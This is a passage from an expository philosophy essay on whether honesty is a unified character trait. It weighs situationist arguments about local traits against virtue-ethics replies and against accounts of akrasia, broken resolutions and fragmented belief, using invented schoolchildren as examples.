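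The number of traits grows very quickly with the number of situational features used to define them. Ten features that are each either present or absent can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. Webber (2007), in *Character, global and local*, calls this a combinatorial explosion and argues that anyone who wanted to improve her character, or to avoid situations that bring out the worst in her, would have to keep a vast record of every situation she had been in and what she did there. It is much easier for Clara to notice that she cares too much about her marks than to keep such a record.

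Very narrow traits may also explain nothing. Doris himself raises this problem with the example of Alberta, who is sometimes quiet but reliably sociable at office parties. Saying that she has the trait of office-party sociability does not explain why she was sociable at the last one, because her behavior at office parties is the only evidence for the trait. Doris replies that broader traits are hardly more informative, and that one can add the motives, goals and values behind a local trait.

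Swanson thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If Alberta's motives are as narrow as the trait, applying only to office parties, the explanation is still circular. If they are broader, such as a wish to get on at work, then they explain her behavior and the local trait does not. The dilemma is serious for Doris if local traits are meant to be the deepest explanation of what people do, but less serious if they are only reliable patterns with some further cause. It is useful for a doctor to know that a patient gets a rash whenever she eats strawberries, even before anyone has found out why.

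We can tell a real pattern from a redescription by testing whether it predicts new behavior. Suppose that over 40 Fridays Clara raises her mark 36 times and leaves it alone four times. We could say she has a trait of raising her mark except on those four dates, which would fit her record but tell us nothing about the next Friday. Now suppose that on each of the four honest Fridays, her best friend was sitting next to her. A trait of raising her mark unless her friend is beside her fits the record equally well, and it also makes a testable prediction. If the pattern holds for the next 40 Fridays, the narrower description is justified. If it does not, the match on those four dates was probably chance, and the simpler description was better.

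Alfano attributes much the same rule to Doris, who would divide traits as finely as confident prediction requires. The rule limits how narrow traits can be, because detail that does not improve the prediction has no purpose. But the traits that predict best may not be the ones that matter morally. De Borba points out that "helpfulness at normal noise levels" is neither a virtue nor a vice, so a theory of virtue that adopted such traits would fit the evidence but no longer be about virtue. Clara's two traits avoid this problem because money and marks differ in ways that people care about, including whom she wrongs. Only observation could settle whether most local traits are like hers or more like the one about noise.

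It is also unclear how broad a local trait may be. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris, despite some attempts, gives no satisfactory account of what counts as a situation. When people seem to treat friends and family more consistently than strangers, he counts dealing with intimates as a separate situation, although friends meet in all sorts of moods and circumstances. If Doris can always redraw the boundaries this way, no amount of consistent behavior would count against his view. Suppose Clara is honest with trip money, shop change and lost purses. Doris could call this one local trait and a virtue theorist could call it a large part of honesty, but they would make the same predictions about her. To disagree about more than the name, they would have to say beforehand how many kinds of situation a trait must cover before it stops being local.

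## How virtue theorists answer the argument

Virtue theorists have challenged almost every step of the situationist argument. Some deny that a virtuous person would show the kind of consistency psychologists looked for, and some doubt that the experiments tested character at all. Others accept that most people are inconsistent but say they never expected virtue to be common. Several philosophers have instead revised the idea of a virtue to fit the evidence, each giving up something that Doris attacked.

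### Consistency by the agent's own lights

Theo, another invented pupil, never keeps money that belongs to someone else and never looks at a classmate's answers. But when his best friend gets stuck on a test, Theo lets him copy his paper. A researcher would record that Theo was honest with money and dishonest on the test. Theo sees nothing in common between stealing and helping a friend, so by his own standards he has been consistent.

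The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar thinks situationists have attacked a conception of character that traditional virtue ethics does not hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her account, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately in judgment, feeling and action, and it requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. The consistency that matters is therefore with a person's own values, goals and plans, and someone who looks erratic to an observer may have it. Swanson similarly argues that virtuous people respond to reasons in particular circumstances, so their outward behavior need not follow a simple pattern.

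In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental results but argues that the situations were poor tests of character. He complains that the researchers ignored how participants understood the situations (their construals), which could differ from how the experimenters classified them. He also complains that they measured some behavior only marginally relevant to the trait and overlooked that a virtue is a disposition to respond as one should. The first two complaints apply to Hartshorne and May's dime test. A child may have thought that nobody wanted the dime in her puzzle box, and pocketing a stray coin is hardly a central case of theft. Snow, in *Virtue as Social Intelligence*, concludes that researchers should compare situations that mean the same thing to the person, not situations that look alike to an observer.

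Construal alone could explain the children's results only if the children often failed to see the tests as tests of honesty. Suppose that when children recognize a test of honesty, half of them are always honest and the other half always cheat. When they don't recognize it, they are equally likely to cheat or not. If each child recognizes each test with probability *p*, the correlation between two tests is *p*². For that to equal 0.20, *p* must be about 0.45, so the children would have to misread more than half of the tests. Chance errors also lower correlations, so the true share of misread tests could be smaller. But it is hard to believe that many fifth graders saw nothing dishonest in changing their answers from a key, especially since most of those who condemned Helen for cheating had cheated themselves.

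A further difficulty is that a virtue includes seeing situations correctly. Theo's friend will hand in answers that the teacher will take to be the friend's own work. If Theo has not noticed this, he is consistent given how he construes the situation, but he is not very alert to deception. If he has noticed and does not care, he is consistently loyal rather than consistently honest.

Alfano argues that having a virtue depends on responding to the reason that defines it. Sreenivasan had proposed that a trait is consistent if a person shows it across situations that call for it in different ways, as different dangers call for courage. Alfano imagines Romo, who would try to save a stranger from a train, a bull or a murderer, but only when in a good mood, and Schlomo, who would try only when not in a good mood. Both pass Sreenivasan's test, but Alfano thinks it makes little sense to credit them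 with the same virtue. A brave person would act whenever the reason to do so was decisive, whatever his mood. By the same standard, an honest person cares about deception wherever it occurs, including in a friend's test paper.

It is also hard to find out how someone construed a situation. Julia Annas suggests that we should explain a person's conduct by starting from that person's own account of it. Alfano objects, citing experiments by Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a taboo act for reasons that the story they had read ruled out, and seldom changed their judgment when the experimenter pointed this out. Theo may likewise have thought of his excuse only after he acted.

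Researchers can still test a construal by using it to predict what someone will do next. Suppose the teacher announces a prize for the best paper, so the friend's copied answers could deprive another child of it. If Theo then stops sharing his paper, he probably did share it earlier because he saw this as harmless help. Without such a test, a defender of virtue could make anyone look consistent by redescribing the situation, just as Doris could make any consistent person's trait look local by redrawing its boundaries.

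### If–then profiles

Snow bases her account on the work of Mischel and Shoda, who think that how a person's behavior changes between situations is part of her personality. An if–then profile sets out what she tends to do in each kind of situation. For example, one child shouts if an adult warns her but is friendly if another child is friendly. Mischel and Shoda explain these profiles by how a person interprets situations and by her expectations, feelings, goals and plans for controlling herself. Features of a situation activate some of these, which activate others. Her behavior can therefore change between situations while her personality stays the same.

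The relevant features of a situation are often not the obvious ones. Mischel and Shoda point out that Hartshorne and May, like most researchers, defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test. Someone who reacts badly to criticism may do so at both the office and the bowling alley, which an observer would class as quite different situations.

At the summer camp, the researchers looked for categories that the children themselves used. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose the five situations to cover combinations of these features.

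The table gives the average correlation between the two halves of each child's record, which would be about zero if the patterns were only noise.

| Behavior | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

All the averages in the first column were statistically significant, but in the second column the averages for whining and prosocial talk were not. Children's aggression therefore followed personal patterns even when all the situations were unpleasant. A caption in Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* describes two campers who were about equally aggressive overall but reacted to very different situations. But the patterns were weakest for prosocial talk, which comes closest to a virtue, and the published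 averages do not include honesty.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalyzed Mischel and Peake's observations of 63 college students. The students' impressions of their own consistency had not predicted how consistently they behaved across situations, but they did predict how stable their if–then profiles were. The average correlation was near 0.5 for students who thought they were consistently conscientious and almost zero for the others. People who feel they have a steady character may be noticing a real pattern in their behavior, though not the one global traits would produce.

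This evidence supports some kind of consistency, but it does not show that people are honest. Clara has an if–then profile: she is honest when handling other people's money and usually cheats when grading her own test. Doris can accept this profile and call it two local traits. Ellen, who is honest because she wants to make a good impression, might tell the truth if anyone could find out and otherwise do whatever suits her. That profile is even simpler than Clara's, and a careful swindler could share it.

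The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theory does not settle whether people's traits are global or local, or whether they are virtues. One result even favors Doris. Shoda found that the more strongly a stable profile characterizes someone, the less consistent she is likely to be across situations. This makes sense, because a person with a pronounced profile changes her behavior more between situations.

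Snow answers that a virtue is a special kind of profile, in which the right motives shape what a person notices, thinks and feels. This definition distinguishes the honest person from Ellen and the swindler, but it also means that behavioral data alone, however detailed, cannot show how many people are honest.

### Traits as inclinations

Doris measures a trait by what a person does, which Webber (2006) thinks is too crude. In *Virtue, Character and Situation*, he defines a trait as a disposition to feel inclined, to a certain degree, to act in a certain way in response to a certain feature of a situation. A situation may arouse several inclinations at once, and the person acts on the strongest combination. Many of Milgram's participants sweated, shook and stammered as they obeyed. Webber takes this as evidence that they were strongly inclined to stop, but more strongly inclined to defer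 to the experimenter.

Invented numbers for the strength of Clara's inclinations show how this could explain her conduct:

| Situation | For honesty | Against honesty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip money | Dislike of deceiving 5, loyalty to classmates 4 | Wish for money 3 | Honest, 9 to 3 |
| Friday test | Dislike of deceiving 5 | Wish for a good mark 7 | Cheats, 7 to 5 |
| Friday test where raising her mark lowers a classmate's | Dislike of deceiving 5, loyalty to classmates 4 | Wish for a good mark 7 | Honest, 9 to 7 |

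Clara dislikes deceiving people equally strongly in all three situations, so on Webber's definition this dislike is a trait she has in all of them, even though her behavior varies. The third row illustrates his main argument for the definition, which is that someone who knows the strength of each inclination can predict what Clara will do in a new combination of circumstances, while someone who knows only that she has one local trait for money and another for marks can't predict this.

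For evidence, Webber turns to an experiment on insults by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. A man bumped into and insulted some white male students at the University of Michigan as they walked down a corridor, while others met nobody. The researchers compared southerners with northerners:

- When students completed a story about a man who sees someone trying to kiss his fiancée, 75 percent of insulted southerners gave it a violent or threatening ending, compared with 20 percent of other southerners.
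- Levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by 79 percent in insulted southerners and 42 percent in other southerners.
- When a very large man walked toward them down the corridor, insulted southerners gave way at about three feet and other southerners at about nine.

The insult made little difference to northerners on any of these measures. Webber argues that a single disposition to feel aggressive when insulted explains all three results, whereas a theory of local traits would need one trait for stories and another for corridors. The results suggest that an inclination can show itself in several ways, but they compare groups of people, so they do not show that any individual was consistent. They also concern insults, not honesty.

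Clara's conduct with money and on ordinary Fridays also does not show how strong her loyalty to classmates is. It would be the same if the table gave that loyalty a strength of 1, but then she would cheat in the third situation too. Predicting what she will do therefore requires an independent measure of how strong her inclinations are. Without one, a defender of traits can explain any lapse by supposing that some other inclination was stronger.

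Alfano raises a similar objection to explaining Milgram's results by a competing trait such as obedience. About 65 percent of participants obeyed fully when the victim was in another room, but 40 percent did when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. The victim's distance did not change how wrong it was to hurt him. This is a difficulty for Webber, who says that a trait must produce an inclination of about the same strength whenever the relevant feature is present. He could reply that suffering is more vivid at close range, so the feature was different. But then he would need to say in advance which differences matter.

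Even if Webber is right, his argument shows only that people have character traits, not that most people are honest. Clara's dislike of deception is real but too weak to stop her from deceiving people on Fridays. Doris could accept this and still say that Clara lacks the virtue of honesty.

### Whether the experiments test character

Critics have also challenged the claim that systematic observation reveals inconsistency. According to Alfano, Sreenivasan holds that an experiment cannot show that anyone lacks a trait if it observes each person only once. Alfano responds by comparing a person who has a virtue such as honesty to a double-headed coin. One toss that lands heads is weak evidence that a coin is double-headed, but one that lands tails proves that it is not.

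The comparison works only if an honest person never lapses. If honest people can sometimes lapse, as Doris allows, one act of cheating is strong evidence, but not proof, that someone is not honest. In any case, Sreenivasan's objection does not apply to Hartshorne and May, who gave the same children many tests.

Other critics doubt that laboratory behavior resembles behavior elsewhere. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security camera recordings of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of the incidents, a far more encouraging result than those of the experiments on passive bystanders. But on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present intervened, so most people still did nothing. Such comparisons give less support to critics of the evidence on honesty, because the Lyon study of bus and tram passengers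 found some connection, though not a strong one, between cheating in a game and traveling without a ticket.

### Virtue as a rare achievement

The most common reply accepts that most people lack the virtues. Plato and Aristotle thought so too. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid bad conduct because they fear the penalties, not because it is shameful, so he would not have been surprised that schoolchildren cheated when they felt safe.

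Weak correlations between tests can occur even if a minority of people are completely honest. Suppose that 200 of 800 children never cheat and the other 600 cheat at random half the time. On any two tests, 150 children will cheat on both, 300 on only one, and 350 on neither. The correlation is 0.20, although a quarter of the children are perfectly consistent. As researchers added tests, the share of children who had never cheated would level off at a quarter. Hartshorne and May found 25 pupils who had not cheated on any of ten tests, but stronger temptations might have reduced that number.

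Alfano calls this reply "the dodge" and argues that it makes virtue ethics much less appealing. Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the philosophers who revived the subject, claimed that much of human behavior would be inexplicable without the virtues, but they can explain very little if hardly anyone has them. Alfano also sees a problem for moral education. Virtue ethicists have criticized other theories for separating a person's motives from the reasons that justify her actions. But a pupil who has to ask what an imaginary honest person would do also separates the two, because she is thinking about the ideal rather than the classmate she might deceive.

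A defender of virtue theory can explain ordinary behavior by states that fall short of virtue. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person, who does the right thing wholeheartedly, from the continent person, who does it despite a contrary desire, and the incontinent person, who gives in. Christine Swanton interprets the distress of Milgram's obedient participants as a sign of incomplete virtue. Virtue theorists can then account for most people's behavior, but they do so through the lesser states rather than virtue itself, and the same person may resist the temptation to cheat on taxes but give in to the temptation to cheat for better marks.

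The objection about education is weaker. A music teacher can use a standard that no pupil will ever reach, provided the pupils can tell when they are getting closer to it. An ideal of honesty could work the same way if teachers knew what brought children closer to it. Hartshorne and May's results suggested that the usual methods did not, but that is a reason to look for better methods, not necessarily to give up the ideal.

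Some virtue ethicists think the argument's standard for virtue is too high. Curzer (2023) argues that if virtuous people thought, felt and acted perfectly on every occasion, nothing would distinguish virtue from heroic virtue. He also thinks it is too strict to deny virtue to people who reliably do good things but not great ones, or who give way only under pressure that would excuse anyone. More people would count as virtuous under a lower standard, but this helps less with honesty than with generosity, because few pupils who raised their own marks could cite that kind of pressure as an excuse.

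A related reply is that Hartshorne and May's subjects were too young. Croom argues that Aristotle would never have expected children to have stable virtues, and cites studies in which adults controlled their impulses more steadily than children did. Those studies measured things such as reaction times and brain development, not honesty. Hartshorne and May also found no material increase in consistency between fifth and eighth grade. Webber, too, thinks data on children cannot count against adults' traits, and he notes that Doris agrees. Doris discusses the schoolchildren mainly for "the interpretive perspective they provide", not as evidence about adults.

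This concession matters more for honesty than for compassion. Without the studies of children, the case against honesty as a global trait has to rest on the studies of adults, which leave it uncertain how much honesty carries over from one kind of situation to another.

### Mixed traits

Christian Miller agrees with Doris that few people have virtues or vices, but thinks most people have global traits of another kind, called mixed traits. A mixed trait is a cluster of dispositions that is too good to be a vice and not good enough to be a virtue. In *Are Most of Us Honest People?*, Miller argues that the evidence on cheating shows most people are neither honest nor dishonest.

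Miller lists some of the dispositions involved in *Aristotle, Contemporary Psychology, and the Space between Virtue and Vice* (2015). Most people believe cheating is wrong. They also want to avoid failure and embarrassment, sometimes by cheating, and to avoid being caught and punished. When cheating would bring a significant benefit, they want that benefit, but they also want to keep seeing themselves as honest and to have others keep seeing them that way.

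Someone with these desires will often cheat a little. Miller imagines Larry, who seldom cheats seriously but might overstate his charitable donations by $50 on a tax form. The passengers in Lyon may have behaved this way. Those with valid tickets reported yellow, the middle prize, more often than chance would produce. Some had probably rolled blue and lied to get €3 when they could have claimed €5. They may have wanted to think well of themselves, or only to avoid looking suspicious to the experimenter. Miller also used the Ten Commandments experiment as evidence. Other researchers failed to reproduce it, but his theory does not depend on it.

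Clara's conduct fits the theory well. She corrects only a few answers each Friday, which may allow her to think that she nearly knew them. Stealing from the envelope would be much harder to excuse. Miller could therefore explain both her honesty and her cheating by one set of beliefs and desires, whereas Doris would attribute two local traits to her. If Clara has a mixed trait, she should become less honest with money when she has a good excuse, such as a classmate who owes her a coin. If she has a separate trait for handling money, there is no particular reason to expect this.

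Miller concedes that most people lack honesty and denies only that their characters are fragmented. That denial depends on how unified a mixed trait is. He writes that people have "dozens and dozens" of dispositions that can lead them to help or not to help, and he considers cheating similarly complex. With so many dispositions to draw on, he may be able to explain any pattern of behavior after the fact, and Doris could reply that a large, loosely connected cluster of dispositions is itself a fragmented character. The theory is most informative where Miller names a few desires and specifies when each will prevail.

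If Miller is right, people are usually wrong when they call someone honest or dishonest. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* disputes this, arguing that the evidence contradicts a key prediction of Miller's theory and suggests that such judgments track real psychological differences. Both could be partly right, since a person whom acquaintances call honest may be more honest than most people and still fall short of Miller's standard for the virtue.

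### Virtue in one area of life

Robert Adams and Neera Badhwar both keep the virtues but limit how far each person's virtue extends. Adams divides virtue into separate modules, and Badhwar goes further by applying the limit to practical wisdom itself. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons*, Badhwar (2014) rejects the assumption that someone with practical wisdom must have it in every part of life, since people's knowledge and emotional capacities are too limited for that. She thinks a teacher who gives his time generously to his students could have the virtue at work and lack it at home. On the view she opposes, he must be just as generous to his parents, siblings and coworkers.

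Badhwar thus comes close to Doris's local traits and concedes that virtue need not be consistent across a whole life. Unlike local traits, however, Badhwar's virtues involve understanding. An accountant with this kind of honesty keeps accurate ledgers, but she also sees why clients need the truth and can apply that understanding to new problems at work.

Honesty is a hard case for this view because the same reason to be honest applies everywhere. A generous person has limited time, so she may have to favor her students over her siblings. But an accountant who understands why it is wrong to deceive a client understands enough to see why it is wrong to deceive her husband. If she lies to him, it may be because she is frightened or because she grew up in a family where everyone lied. Badhwar can explain the lapse that way, but a critic could say it shows that the accountant's understanding was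 shallow.

### Virtue that depends on other people

Maria Merritt accepts that people's conduct depends on their surroundings and argues that virtue can depend on them too. She draws on David Hume rather than Aristotle and holds that relationships and institutions help sustain a person's good conduct. She therefore recommends choosing one's social settings carefully rather than trying to build a character that can resist every temptation. The shared codes that Hartshorne and May described would be an example of this social support. A pupil in a class that despises cheating may be honest for years because her classmates expect it.

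Merritt gives up the idea that a virtue must survive hostile conditions, which is the part of globalism that Doris attacks most directly. She still holds that a virtue is stable for as long as the surroundings last. This is a serious loss for honesty, because people most need an honest colleague when everyone else in the office is covering something up. Alfano adds that some influences, such as a person's moods, are not social, so good company cannot fully solve the problem. Webber notes that people have only limited power to choose their situations.

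Peter Goldie also accepts fragmentation but hopes that people can overcome it. Someone who is honest only in certain situations, and approves of being honest in them, can use foresight and strength of will to extend the habit to other situations. Goldie's account therefore requires foresight and strength of will to be less tied to particular situations than other traits are.

In *Character as Moral Fiction*, Alfano proposes that people can make someone more virtuous by saying that she already is, because such labels work as self-fulfilling prophecies. Children become more studious when adults tell them that they are hard-working, and adults become more generous when others call them generous. Elsewhere he uses the term "factitious virtue" for conduct that imitates a global virtue without coming from one. He also recommends arranging surroundings to encourage good behavior, and cites an experiment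 in which people put 2.76 times as much money into an honesty box when a picture of eyes hung above it. Other researchers have since disputed evidence of this kind.

Alfano's proposal makes the largest concession to Doris. He assumes that most people lack robust honesty and tries to produce honest behavior by other means. His evidence for labels concerns hard work and generosity, and a person can be hardworking or generous without being perfectly reliable. But he holds that honesty requires nearly perfect consistency, so a label that led Clara to leave her mark alone on five Fridays out of ten would improve her conduct without making her honest.

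Using this method to encourage honesty can itself involve lying. A teacher who knows that Clara cheats on the Friday tests would be lying if she told Clara that she is an honest girl. The teacher could truthfully praise Clara for never taking a coin from the envelope. But if Miller is right that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking themselves honest, this praise could either encourage Clara to be honest on Fridays or convince her that a few corrected answers do not count.

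## Fragmented honesty compared with weakness of will and changed judgment

Some rivals to Doris's explanation hold that Clara does have a single standard of honesty. She may think it wrong to raise her mark and do it anyway. She may have resolved to stop and then given in. Or she may persuade herself each Friday that correcting a few words does no harm. All of these assume that she has a judgment or resolution about honesty that covers both the Friday test and the trip money, and that on Fridays she breaks or revises it. If her honesty is fragmented, she has no such judgment, and whatever keeps her from taking coins never gave her a reason not to raise her marks.

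Clara's marks would look the same in every case. To choose between the explanations, her teacher would need to know what she thinks and feels, and how she behaves when the circumstances change.

### Acting against one's own judgment

The usual modern definition of akrasia comes from a 1970 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses at length. By that definition, Clara is akratic if she raises her mark intentionally, believes she could leave it alone, and judges that doing so would be better, all things considered.

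Socrates denied that anyone acts this way, and the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued for the same conclusion. Hare held that a judgment such as "I ought to leave my mark alone" serves to guide conduct. It can do so only if it answers the question of what to do, so it must entail a command to oneself, "Let me leave it alone." Anyone who sincerely accepts a command to herself obeys it if she can do so now. So if Clara raises her mark, either she cannot help it or she does not really judge that she ought to leave it alone. When she says that raising it is wrong, she may mean only that her teacher would call it wrong.

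Davidson was certain that akrasia occurs, but he saw why people doubt it. If someone judges one action better than another, it seems she wants to do it more, and if she wants to do it more and thinks she is free to choose, it seems she will do it if she does either intentionally. His solution was to distinguish judgments made in light of particular reasons from unconditional judgments, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) illustrate with someone tempted by cake. Clara judges that it is best to leave her mark alone in light of everything she has considered, and that it is best to raise it in light of her wish for a good mark. She then mistakenly sets aside the other reasons she accepts, draws her final, unconditional conclusion from the wish alone, and acts on it.

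Sergio Tenenbaum points out that many philosophers deny that a weak-willed person reaches this final conclusion in favor of what she does. But on either version, Clara has an overall judgment against raising her own mark.

### Breaking a resolution and changing one's mind

The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. A resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. If Clara resolves on Thursday night to leave her mark alone and gives in on Friday morning, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense.

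A person can be akratic without breaking a resolution. *What in the world is weakness of will?* gives the example of a smoker who sincerely admits that it would be best to stop but has never resolved to. She acts against her judgment each time she smokes, but she has no resolution to break. Abandoning a resolution is also not always weak. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle mentions Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, who agrees to deceive a man but cannot go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle praises him for giving up the plan.

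Holton thinks temptation often causes a judgment shift, a change in what a person judges best. With the answer key in front of her, Clara may decide that she nearly knew three of the words and that it is fair to count them. If she then counts them, she breaks Thursday's resolution without acting against her judgment at the time. Her intention to keep the resolution despite temptation should have prevented this, but *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine that intention as easily as the original one. If so, Holton has not explained how people keep their resolutions, but Clara still broke one.

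A judgment shift can also be permanent. Clara may have concluded long ago that the Friday test is private practice and that nobody relies on the mark. In that case she has a single standard of honesty, which she thinks does not apply to practice. Her teacher could check by telling the class that the marks will go into their school reports. If Clara excused herself because nobody relied on the marks, she should now stop raising them. If she has no general standard, the announcement gives her no new reason to be honest and may give her a stronger reason to cheat.

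### Conflict, regret, reasons and recurrence

The explanations lead one to expect different things before and after Clara raises her mark:

| | Before | Afterwards | Reasons she gives | Later Fridays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | She is torn between the mark and what she thinks right | Regret, even if nobody asks | "I knew it was wrong" | She gives in when the temptation is strong and resists when it is weak |
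| Broken resolution | She tries not to reopen the question | Annoyance at having given in | "I had decided not to" | She does better for a while after each new resolution |
| Judgment shift | Any conflict ends when she finds an excuse | No regret unless she changes her mind again | An excuse for this test | She finds another excuse, or no longer needs one |
| Fragmentation | No conflict with a general standard of honesty, though she may fear getting caught | No regret at having broken such a standard | Reasons about marks that she never connects with money | She does the same whenever the same circumstances return |

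None of these signs is decisive. People can be akratic without any visible struggle. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes J. L. Austin's story of a college dinner where he gives in to the temptation to take two portions of an ice cream dessert that is divided into one for each person. He doesn't snatch them or lose control, and he remarks that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". So Clara's calm on a Friday is weak evidence of fragmentation. A struggle can also be hard to recognize. On Holton's view, as *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes it, the effort of willpower lies in refusing to reconsider, so a pupil trying hard to keep her resolution may simply be looking out of the window.

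Aristotle relied more on regret. He thought akratic people are prone to remorse, while people who do wrong out of conviction are not. He compared akrasia to epilepsy, which comes and goes, and vice to a chronic disease such as consumption.

Clara could be akratic even though she raises her mark nine Fridays out of ten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have mostly discussed single weak-willed acts rather than weakness as a trait. Davidson's definition is compatible with someone being akratic every week. Clara could also be akratic while giving in only over marks. Aristotle allowed that people can be akratic about money, honor or anger in particular, though he thought this was akrasia only in an extended sense. If Clara cares much more about marks than about coins, she could be akratic about marks alone for years, and her conduct would be as stable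 and as narrow as any local trait.

Even sincere regret does not show that Clara has a single standard of honesty. If she lies awake on Friday night because she raised her mark, she must think it wrong to raise marks, but a different judgment may keep her from taking the trip money. She may have learned at home not to steal and at school not to cheat, without connecting the two rules. If she keeps one and breaks the other, she shows both weakness of will and fragmented honesty.

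To find out whether one judgment covers both money and marks, someone would have to change it in one setting and look for an effect in the other. Suppose an older cousin, talking only about school tests, convinces Clara that deception is fine when nobody loses by it. If one judgment covers both, she should also become less reluctant to borrow a coin from the envelope on Friday and secretly put it back on Monday. If she has two separate rules, her attitude to the envelope should stay the same.

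### Rules that a person overlooks or ignores

Nora, another pupil, sincerely believes that nobody should ever cheat. On Friday she fills in two blanks from the answer key, thinking of this as finishing her paper. Aristotle describes how a person can know a general rule and still act against it because she does not have in mind the particular fact that makes it relevant. In Nora's case, that fact is that copying from the key is cheating.

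Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, tells a similar story about a friend. The power went out while the friend was watching a film, so he went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. He knew how computers work but failed to apply that knowledge. One can often distinguish this kind of failure from ignorance by how a person reacts to the mistake. If Nora is embarrassed as soon as her teacher mentions the blanks, she probably knew that copying from a key is cheating, whereas she probably did not know if she asks why it counts as cheating.

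Either way, Nora is not akratic by Davidson's definition, because at the time she did not judge it better to leave the blanks empty. She had not reconsidered a resolution or changed her mind either. One oversight does not make her honesty fragmented, since the rule affects what she does as soon as she sees that it applies. But if she made the same mistake every Friday despite reminders, and never made a similar one with money, it would be hard to argue that her rule governs her marks.

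Oscar changes his answers to raise his mark and seems untroubled until his teacher asks about it. Then he is suddenly close to tears. The question may only have frightened him, or it may have changed his mind about what he did, or reminded him of something he already believed. Egan illustrates the last possibility with Lucille, who cannot recall the name of the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it is Gretl. Oscar's regret could likewise be sincere even if the belief behind it played no part when he changed his answers.

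Aristotle warned against relying on what people say in such a state, because someone overcome by passion can recite moral sayings like an actor reciting lines. Oscar's later conduct is better evidence. He might admit what he did on earlier Fridays that the teacher hadn't asked about, or leave his next mark alone when nobody is likely to ask.

Rosa is the hardest case. She can explain why raising a mark deceives the teacher, and she makes no excuses, yet she raises her own marks every week without sign of conflict. The same judgment seems to keep her honest with money. Hare would deny that she really holds this judgment about her marks. By Davidson's definition she does hold it, and she is akratic. Doris could say that her honesty is fragmented, since a judgment that never affects what she does with her marks does not dispose her to be honest about them.

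These descriptions differ on whether someone can hold a judgment that has no influence on what she does. Rosa's teacher could look for an influence by making the temptation smaller. A pupil with no scruples about marks would take even a trivial gain if it required no effort or risk. If Rosa raises her mark only when something important depends on it, her judgment restrains her, but a stronger desire can outweigh it. If she raises it even for a trivial gain, the judgment does not influence her on Fridays, and it makes little difference whether one calls her akratic or fragmented. Davidson later brought the two ideas closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, he suggested in 1982 that akrasia makes most sense when systems within one mind operate partly independently.

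### Fragmented beliefs

In the same year, the American philosopher David Lewis described fragmentation in his own beliefs. In *Logic for Equivocators*, he recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he never used them all at once. He drew on different fragments in different situations, and each fragment was consistent.

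Egan imagines that someone with these beliefs would point across the street to show which way was north when on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when on the train. The person would not act as though Princeton had an impossible geometry in either place. Egan therefore models the person's beliefs as an atlas whose different maps are consulted at different times, rather than as a single map with a contradiction on it. A full description has to include what is on each map and when the person uses it.

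Someone may even use two maps at once. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about a man who plays expert chess while giving other players sincere but terrible advice. Similarly, a pupil could raise her own mark while sincerely telling the boy beside her that he should not raise his.

Clara's beliefs may be fragmented like Lewis's. She always believes that the teacher takes a Friday mark to show how many words a pupil knew. When she hears that another pupil has raised a mark, she thinks the pupil has deceived the teacher, but when she holds her own paper, she thinks she is deceiving nobody. The three beliefs conflict, but she never considers them together.

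Doris's fragments are dispositions to act, whereas Lewis's are sets of beliefs, and a person can have either kind without the other. Clara may understand that taking coins and raising marks are both dishonest but care only about not taking coins, in which case her beliefs are unified but her traits are fragmented. Another pupil may have a strong, general dislike of deceiving people but raise her mark because she does not see, at that moment, that doing so deceives anyone. Her conduct is then inconsistent because her beliefs are fragmented.

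A teacher could help the second pupil by getting her to think about her own paper and other people's at the same time. Lewis reports that as soon as his own fragmentation ended, he came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest. Clara would learn nothing new from the same conversation if her beliefs were already unified, whether her traits were fragmented or she was akratic. Aristotle quotes the proverb "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" about trying to persuade people who already agree.

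Egan also points out that new evidence often changes some of a person's maps and not others. A lesson on honesty might therefore change what a child says in a class discussion but not what she believes with an answer key in her hand. This separation can be useful because it limits the damage a badly formed belief can do. If Clara has picked up the idea from older pupils that everybody corrects their marks, it is better for that idea to guide her only on Fridays than to also affect how she handles money.

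The theory has the same weakness as very narrow local traits. A theorist who can add a new fragment for every act can fit any behavior without explaining it. Egan thinks it is urgent to find limits on fragments, and mentions a proposal that they should correspond to how the mind actually stores information. Attributing fragmented beliefs to Clara is useful only if it leads to a new prediction, such as that she will stop raising her mark once she thinks about the conflicting beliefs together.

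### Moral knowledge and conduct

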